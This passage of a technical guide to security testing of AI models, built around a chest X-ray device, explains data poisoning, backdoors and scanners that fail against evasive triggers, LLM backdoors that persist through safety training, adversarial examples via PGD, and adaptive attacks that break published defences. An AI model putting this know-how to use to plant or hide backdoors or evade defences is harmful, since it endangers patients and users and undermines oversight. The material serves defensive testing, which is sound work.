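These are good reasons to widen the budget, but not to drop small changes from it. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a device that fails against small changes also fails against the stronger attacker. Passing a test with small changes is much weaker evidence, because the device may still fail against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues offer a better way to set the limits, which is to ask what the attacker has to preserve. Someone who wants to delay a patient's treatment needs an X-ray that raises no suspicion in the radiology department, but it need not look identical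 to the original. The requirement for the X-ray device should therefore also cover small shifts and rotations, changes of contrast, and the kinds of marks that scanners and technicians leave on images.

### Do real attackers use the methods that researchers test?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a different complaint in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Gradients are the calculations white-box attackers usually use to find the most damaging small changes to an input. The paper reports no incidents involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place used 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

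*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker was assumed to be a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of the detection model. Even in the version with partial knowledge of the access logs, the attacker had to know of nearly 25,000 access requests from a single week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection to attacks on software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders normally cannot query the model.

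Recent evidence mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues on what is common:

- **Manipulated inputs** are frequent where there is money to be made, but the methods are crude. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on Microsoft's own tests, recommends trying simple techniques first because real adversaries are more likely to use them.
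- **Model extraction** is frequent against commercial chatbots. Google (2026) reported many attempts by private companies to extract its models, but no direct attacks on its most advanced models by the well-resourced hacking groups that security firms track.
- **Model inversion and supply-chain compromise** both appear in breach surveys. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Inversion was the costliest kind, at an average of $6.07 million. A year earlier the share was 13%, and ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* reports that most of those attacks came through suppliers' apps, interfaces or plug-ins.

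None of this evidence is specific to medical devices. All 602 organisations in IBM's 2026 study had suffered a breach, so its percentages do not show how often an ordinary organisation is attacked.

The absence of gradient attacks from incident records is weaker evidence than it looks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit the entries in the AI Incident Database. If someone used faint noise to suppress a flag, the hospital would see an apparently ordinary miss, and nobody would have a reason to report an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers.

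Testing with gradients is also useful even if no attacker ever uses them, because it is an efficient way to find inputs on which the device fails, and cruder methods may be able to cause some of the same failures. Still, the developer should distinguish between attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The X-ray device could have a strict criterion for cropping, blurring and other crude alterations, and a looser one for white-box attacks.

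### Judging likelihood without incident data

Raff and colleagues show how to calculate whether hardening a model is worthwhile. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by hardening it, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model errs no more often under attack than on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening breaks even when *z* = *pA*. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, hardening can lower accuracy by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

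The acceptable loss is much larger when errors caused by attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. If such an error does *r* times as much harm, the same reasoning gives *z* = *rpA*/(1 − *p* + *rp*). With *r* = 100 and 1 attack in 10,000 inputs, the acceptable loss rises to about 0.94 percentage points. For the X-ray device, *r* could well be high, because an attacker can pick the sickest patients or suppress many flags on the same night.

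Estimating *p* is harder. Raff and colleagues rely on judgement and conclude that most companies do not need hardened models. They put the likelihood of poisoning near zero, partly because they found no real cases of poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge of the model. However, they excluded attacks carried out without algorithms, and the poisoning of Gmail's spam filter shows that simple methods can be enough. They make an exception for models that attackers can reverse-engineer because users have the software. This exception would cover the X-ray device if hospitals ran the model on their own computers.

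A hospital can set an upper limit on *p* by auditing its images. If it compares 3,000 randomly chosen images with the scanner's originals and finds none altered, then fewer than about 0.1% of images were altered in that period, with 95% confidence. The calculation is valid because the auditor, unlike an attacker, chooses at random. But in a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year, 0.1% is 50 patients, and finding no altered images one year does not rule out an attack the next.

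Judging how easy an attack would be, as the FDA recommends, is therefore more useful than guessing its frequency. Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker would need beforehand, whether having it would already mean a wider security failure, and whether existing protections would stop them. For the X-ray device, an intruder needs access to the hospital network and a copy of the model. Both are plausible, because ransomware gangs have gained such access before and the model was developed from a public one. The answers need regular review because AI is making attacks faster and cheaper to launch, according to IBM.

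### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Even a device that passes may lose 2 flags in 100 to an attacker within the budget, and more to one who exceeds it. Someone has to decide that this is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for meeting the requirements, so a named manager with the power to stop the release should take advice from clinicians and sign the criterion before testing starts. The testers should not make this decision, because they know how the device performs but not how much harm a delayed diagnosis does. The hospital must also accept some of the risk. If the threat model assumes that intruders cannot reach the scanner, the hospital must know this and agree to protect it.

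The patient bears the harm but has no part in setting the budget or the acceptance criterion, so an outside assessor should examine both, and the reasons for them, as well as the test result.

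## How can a developer show that a model was not poisoned?

A poisoned model can pass its accuracy tests, because it may fail only on inputs the attacker chose. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that medical models fine-tuned (trained further) on poisoned data scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The developer of the X-ray device therefore needs other evidence. It can examine the training data, poison a copy of that data to test its defences, scan the finished model for backdoors, or train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad records.

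### How poisoning works

The simplest poisoning attack is to supply many wrong labels, which lowers accuracy overall. Developers are likely to notice this if they test on data the attacker could not reach. They may miss it if they randomly split one collection of hospital images into training and test sets, because both sets then contain the same kinds of wrong label.

A more careful attacker targets chosen cases, such as images from one type of scanner, and leaves accuracy elsewhere almost unchanged. This can work even if every label is correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker might make faint changes to an X-ray of healthy lungs until the model represents it internally in almost the same way as a particular X-ray with a collapsed lung. A radiologist correctly labels the altered image "no collapsed lung". Training on that image and label makes the model more likely to give the targeted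 X-ray the same label. The attacker needs a similar model to calculate the changes, and could use the public pretrained model.

A model learns to respond to a backdoor's trigger because, in the poisoned examples, the trigger predicts the label more reliably than anything else in the image. BadNets, a 2017 demonstration that used small patches as triggers, included a classifier that misread stop signs carrying the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history for a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. It also describes naturally occurring triggers, such as a red car, for which the attacker changes only the labels. On chest X-rays, a pacemaker could be such a trigger.

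### How much poison is enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples in the training data matters more than their percentage, the measure researchers used previously. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally trained the larger ones on more text.

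The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

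Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the developer of the X-ray device does. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more poisoned data. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text.

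Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government agency's summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 AI-written articles, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. This effect is much weaker than that of a working backdoor, but any user who asked about vaccines could encounter it. The researchers' institution, NYU Langone, says they are developing ways to reduce such harm.

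Neither study used images, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to the X-ray device. But both show that poisoning can succeed even when the attacker controls a tiny percentage of the training data. The example requirement for the device assumed an attacker who controls 3% of the retraining images, which is 1,500 images if there are 50,000 in total. The developer should state the attacker's budget as both a percentage and a number of images.

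### Screening the data

The simplest evidence comes from checking the records before training for near-duplicates, unusual marks, and labels that disagree with a second radiologist's reading. If the second radiologist re-reads a random sample, the results also support a statistical claim. For the developer to be 95% confident that fewer than 250 of its 50,000 images (0.5%) have wrong labels, the radiologist would have to re-read about 600 images and find no wrong labels, by the 3/*n* approximation. With a million images, 250 is 0.025%, and the radiologist would have to re-read about 12,000. If the number of poisoned images an attacker needs stays constant as datasets grow, the number the radiologist has to re-read grows in proportion to the dataset.

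Such an audit finds only what the auditor can recognise. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so the second radiologist would agree with all of them. Software that looks for outliers might do better, but Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop poisoning of the human preference data used to train language models. Souly and colleagues mention another attack, in which a model learned to respond to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would find nothing.

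Screening is still worth doing because it makes crude attacks harder and limits how many bad records get through. It is better evidence when the developer plants poisoned records as a test and reports what share its checks catch.

### Poisoning one's own training run

The developer can test its screening by poisoning a copy of its own training data. For the X-ray device, testers would copy the retraining set and add a trigger to some of the images from the largest hospital, which supplied 3% of the total. They would leave the labels unchanged and pass the whole set through the normal screening. The developer would then train a model on whatever remained, add the trigger to X-rays that the model correctly flags, and count how many are no longer flagged, which the requirement limits to 2 in 100.

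The developer should run the same test on a second model trained the same way but without poison. If the trigger covers part of the lung, some flags may disappear from that model's output too, and without this comparison the developer would attribute their loss to the poison.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest some other precautions. The researchers tested the model with the real trigger, with similar-looking triggers and with no trigger. A backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger is harder to find by accident. They also repeated each training run, because chance affects the outcome, and varied the number of poisoned documents. If they had tried only 100, they might have concluded that their models were resistant.

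Retraining an X-ray model a dozen times may be affordable, but repeating the full training of a large language model is not. For some experiments, Souly and colleagues instead resumed training from a halfway checkpoint that another project had published.

A test in which testers deliberately poison training data covers the whole process, including the screening, and gives a number to compare with the acceptance criterion. The result depends on the testers' skill. They should know the defences and design poison to get past them, as a real attacker might. A pass does not show that the model's actual training data is clean, because someone may already have poisoned it in a way the testers did not try.

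### Scanning the finished model

A backdoor scanner examines the trained model itself, so it can help when the developer has no access to the training data, as with the public pretrained model. Weight analysis, one of two main approaches that Reese and colleagues describe, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, often by comparing them with those of models known to be clean. It is fast but works less well on large models.

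Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible output, the scanner searches for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards that output. In a clean image classifier, the pattern usually has to be fairly large, so a tiny one that works for one output may indicate a backdoor. The method takes a lot of computation and can miss triggers that are large, complex or similar to ordinary features of the data. It is also harder to use on the X-ray device, which has only two outputs to compare.

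The TrojAI programme tested competing teams' scanners on secret sets of models, some with planted backdoors. It scored the scanners by AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Over five rounds with image classifiers, the best trigger-inversion scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

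Scores in that range are useful but far from proof. If a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and passes 90% of clean ones, a pass cuts the odds that a model is poisoned by a factor of nine. That is somewhat reassuring if the odds were low to begin with, but not if someone had a strong reason to attack this product.

Clean models can also trigger false alarms. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An X-ray model might learn that one hospital's marker usually appears on images of healthy patients. The developer should fix such a shortcut anyway, since an attacker could exploit it by adding the marker to an image.

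Recent scanners for language models have better scores, but each has a known weakness:

- **BAIT** looks for outputs that are suspiciously easy to draw out of the model. It achieved a perfect AUC in a TrojAI round. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) then tested it on a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input, and BAIT did not detect it.
- **Microsoft's 2026 scanner** samples text from the model in the hope that it has memorised its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. (With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.) *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same kind of sampling on a backdoor with a vaguer trigger, an obsessive interest in a fictional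 franchise. Only 1 of 512 samples had anything to do with it.
- **A weight-reading method** from November 2026 needs neither data nor a run of the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Against an attacker who knew how the method worked, it succeeded in 0 of 16, and the attacker gave up nothing in effectiveness.

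The last result matters most for a safety-critical component. A scanner's success rate on ordinary backdoors measures how well it detects attacks that were not designed to evade it, but the attacker in the X-ray device's threat model knows the device's defences. A developer who relies on a scan should therefore report how well the scanner detects backdoors designed to evade it.

### A certificate against poisoning

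Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change the model's answer, without trying to detect it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and outputs the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based on its content, so inserting or deleting a record affects only one part and can change only one vote.

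Suppose the X-ray device consists of 51 such models, and for one image they vote 38 to 13 for "collapsed lung". If *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up, the number of insertions or deletions the answer is certain to survive is

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here the result is 12 in either case. In the worst case, 12 changes turn 12 votes and make the count 26 to 25, so the answer stands. A thirteenth could reverse it. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may land in a different part. The certificate therefore covers only 6 altered records.

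The guarantee also works in reverse, so it is useful to a developer who does not know whether the data is clean. If models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 38 to 13, removing up to 12 poisoned insertions from that data would not have changed the answer. This also holds for an image that carries a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that protection against backdoors depends on the assumption that the trigger would not also fool models trained on clean data. If it would, the attacker can succeed by manipulating inputs, without poisoning the data.

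The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi on three standard image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
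|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Ordinary networks trained on all the photographs exceed 90% accuracy, so a drop to 70% is a large loss in exchange for withstanding 9 changes. Adding models helps only while each one can still learn from its share of the data. Training time is less of a problem, because the 50 photograph models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor and could have been trained in parallel. But in use, the X-ray device would have to run 51 models on every image instead of one.

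Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. On the photographs, 1,000 such models reached 89% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. This doesn't help with the example requirement, in which the attacker controls images but not labels.

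The ordinary certificate also falls far short of that requirement. To tolerate 1,500 inserted images, the device would need more than 3,000 models, each trained on about 17 of the 50,000 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each record in several models, but there may be little room for further gains of this kind. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs *n* clean records to predict accurately, the number of poisoned records that a training set of *N* records can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data.

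The developer might do better to divide the data by hospital. If all the images from one hospital go to the same model, an attacker who controls that hospital can change only one vote, however many images the hospital supplies. A vote of 38 to 13 would then stand even if attackers corrupted the data of 12 models. The developer would have to prevent anyone from submitting images under another hospital's name. A model trained on patients from only one or two hospitals may also do badly on patients from the others.

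No version of the certificate covers the pretrained model. If all 51 models started from the same public pretrained model, a backdoor in it could change every vote.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The publisher of a pretrained model controls the whole training process, so it can do more than poison data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the publisher can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

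One of their constructions works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that changes the output when the finest details of an input, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness, contain a valid signature. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so the two have practically the same accuracy. This guarantee applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone who examined the file might notice the added component.

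Their other constructions stay hidden even from testers who have the parameters and the training data. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The tampered numbers contain a hidden pattern, and telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proofs cover two simple types of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, but not the deep networks that developers use for X-rays.

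The theorem therefore assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. Much of digital security depends on similar hardness assumptions, so the assumption about the trainer deserves more scrutiny. It can apply to the publisher of the pretrained model, but not to a hospital that only supplies images.

Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through poisoned labels cannot achieve the same secrecy. For the attack to succeed, training has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. The training procedure is therefore a practical way to learn that rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Experiments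 on four language models were consistent with this.

Kaneko's proof does not show that scanners can always find poison. It assumes the defender already has examples of inputs with and without the trigger, while the developer of the X-ray device would not know that a trigger exists. It also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned images themselves, as in a clean-label attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

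A developer that cannot rule out a backdoor can still try to disable any that exists. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. Results for ordinary backdoors are mixed. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a removal method that needs no knowledge of the trigger and reduced the attack's success rate from 95–99% to under 1% on several types of text trigger. But Reese and colleagues describe language models with planted backdoors that persisted through standard safety training. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught those models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

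A developer can also add random noise to each input to try to destroy the trigger. This works only if the developer knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a method with a proof. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not any are present. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with different values of *u*, the majority answer is almost certainly correct. An attacker who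 has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never enters that pair directly.

The same idea can neutralise even an undetectable backdoor in a machine-learning model, however the attacker built the model. But the true answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Nobody has shown that the presence of a collapsed lung depends on an X-ray's pixels in this way, so the developer cannot yet use this proof.

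The remaining option is to deny the attacker control of the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm, with random numbers that the customer supplied or could verify. This would take far more computing than training alone, and it suits a customer who already knows exactly which algorithm to run. The developer of the X-ray device could instead train a model on hospital images from its own random starting point, without using the pretrained model. The publisher could then no longer poison the model through pretraining, but the model would probably be less accurate, and the hospital images could still contain poison.

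## How is resistance to manipulated inputs tested?

A model trained on clean data, with no backdoor, can still give wrong outputs when someone manipulates its inputs. Testers measure its resistance by searching for alterations, within the limits the test allows, that cause wrong outputs. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Finding few of them may mean that the model is resistant or that the search was poor, so much of the work in a good test goes into ruling out a poor search.

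### How an attack finds an adversarial example

Training uses a loss function *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), a number that is high when a model with parameters *θ* gives a poor answer to input *x*, whose correct answer is *y*. The training algorithm adjusts *θ* to lower the loss. A white-box attacker leaves the parameters alone and alters the input to raise it:

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over every alteration *δ* that changes no pixel by more than *ε*

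An X-ray has far too many possible alterations to try them all. The attacker instead calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇*L*, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), then takes many small steps:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same step size *α*. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has moved further than *ε* from its original value back to that limit. Suppose *ε* is 1% of the brightness range, *α* is 0.25%, and a pixel starts at 40% brightness. If the gradient keeps pointing towards higher brightness, the pixel reaches 41% after four steps and stays there. The attacker recalculates the gradient at every step because the best direction changes as the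 image does.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixels, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, then moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.002. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum when the input changes only slightly.

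Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested PGD on a model very similar to the one in the X-ray device. They fine-tuned a public pretrained network to recognise collapsed lungs, and it classified 94.9% of ordinary test images correctly. After 20 steps of PGD, with each pixel's value changed by at most 0.02, it classified none correctly. The researchers could not see the changes. The model's average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%, so a rule that sent low-confidence images to a human would not have caught the attack.

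### Attacks without the model file

An attacker who can only query a model has to find by trial and error which changes to an input will change its output. If the model returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the score responds. The X-ray device returns only a flag or no flag, which gives less information per query. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that still work in this case, by moving an image along the boundary between the two outputs.

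Testers can also attack a substitute model and check whether the altered inputs fool the target. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as their target, attacked it with PGD, and gave the altered X-rays to the target, whose accuracy fell to 15.1%. Keeping the model file secret therefore helped very little, although the attacker did know the design. Transfer depends partly on the complexity of the substitute, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so a tester who tries only one substitute may underestimate the danger.

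Some alterations work on many different images. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes a single noise pattern that succeeded in more than 80% of attempts against pneumonia detectors. An attacker could prepare such a pattern in advance and add it to every image without doing any calculation at the hospital.

Finlayson and colleagues also made patches that work on any image. With the patch added, accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 0% for a white-box attacker and 9.7% for an attacker who had used a substitute model. As a control, they pasted in patches cut from the real images that the model had classified most confidently, and accuracy fell only to 92.1%. The drop therefore came from the optimised pattern and not from covering part of the lung. A patch large enough to work may be obvious to a radiologist. But signing images at the scanner would not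 stop someone from putting the patch in front of the scanner, because the signed image would already contain it.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the algorithm first attacks the current model to create adversarial examples, then trains on them with their correct labels. In symbols, it looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average of

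max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)

where the maximum is again over every alteration within the budget. If the attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing.

The RobustBench leaderboard shows the progress so far. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image datasets, under white-box and black-box attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. The last column shows how much less accurate the leaderboard's models were on unaltered images than ordinary models of exactly the same design. It covers every model for which Bunzel found such a match.

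| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 3.1% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss some recent progress. They also come from tests on everyday photographs, and a model that only has to decide whether a lung has collapsed might lose less accuracy. But even a much smaller loss would be hard to justify for the X-ray device. In the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, with 95% accuracy and one attack in 10,000 inputs, a loss of 8.5 points is worthwhile only if an error caused by an attack does nearly 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The calculation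 also assumes the hardened model is as accurate under attack as on other inputs, which is not true of any model in the table.

Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. A developer can easily avoid this by training ordinary and robust versions of the X-ray model on the same data and reporting the accuracy of each.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A model hardened against small pixel changes may still fail on rotated images. In the pneumonia study that used a single noise pattern, retraining on adversarial examples did little to help.

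### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences that need less computation seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. Suppose the X-ray device rounded each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD gets stuck at its starting point. The device would appear nearly perfectly resistant in the test, even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if that step were missing, and use it to find changes large enough to survive rounding.

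An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of defences that hid the gradient and were defeated by attacks that approximated it. They also cite a team that broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and another that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. Later work showed that reliably detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

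Work on language models has repeated the same mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attempts to misuse or hijack these models. Most of the papers introducing the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or generic search methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

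Nasr and colleagues placed no tight limit on computing power, which could be seen as too high a standard because real attackers have budgets. They argue that a defence is not secure in any lasting sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. For the X-ray device, it would be sensible to let testers use plenty of computing power and report how much each successful attack needed, so that readers can judge whether a ransomware gang could afford it.

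RobustBench deals with weak testing by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, on every model. This makes results comparable and stops developers from choosing an easy attack. But developers can tune a defence to a fixed test, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which its organisers say cannot be standardised. Developers should therefore treat AutoAttack as the minimum test.

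Several simple checks help to show whether a test has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

- **Compare the attacks.** A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows. If black-box attacks succeed more often, something is wrong with the white-box ones.
- **Remove the limit.** An attacker who may change every pixel completely can replace the X-ray with a picture of healthy lungs. If the attack still fails to suppress the flag, the attack is broken.
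- **Search for longer.** If doubling the number of steps uncovers many more failures, the testers stopped too early.

Testers should also try several budgets, because the defence that looks better at one budget can look worse at another.

### Alterations that look like ordinary X-rays

A limit on pixel changes excludes many alterations that a radiologist would accept as normal. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, searched for some of these alterations with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The model redraws an X-ray according to a text description, and the attack adjusts the numerical form of that description until the classifier mislabels the redrawn image. Because the model generates images that resemble its training images, the changes look less like added noise.

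The team tested classifiers for atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates, and classifiers that look for 15 conditions at once. Under attack, AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing) fell to between 0.39 and 0.56 for atelectasis. Clinicians' interpretations were unchanged for 95.9% of the images altered to attack the atelectasis classifiers, but for only 73.8% of those altered to attack the 15-condition classifiers.

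For about a quarter of the altered images in the 15-condition test, the clinicians' interpretation changed too, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer on those images. A test of the X-ray device also needs clinicians to read the altered images whenever the permitted alterations go beyond faint noise.

Pal and colleagues also report that their method did more damage than PGD. This comparison is less convincing, because PGD reduced AUC to zero on the collapsed-lung classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked. The ranking may depend on the budget and number of steps given to each method. It is safer to test with both, since a model that resists one can fail against the other.

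### From the laboratory to the road

Attacks on a camera in the physical world have to survive changes in distance, angle and light, and also get past the rest of the system. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign recognition in a commercial car. It was not clear how many other cars had the same weakness.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from sign-recognition software. They had no access to the cars' own software, so they designed the stickers on two public models. They tried the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and ran each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model three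 times.

The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Laboratory results also did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a reported rate of 18.9%.

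Part of the explanation may lie outside the recognition model. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. If there were ten independent moments and the attack worked 90% of the time at each, it would hide the sign only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

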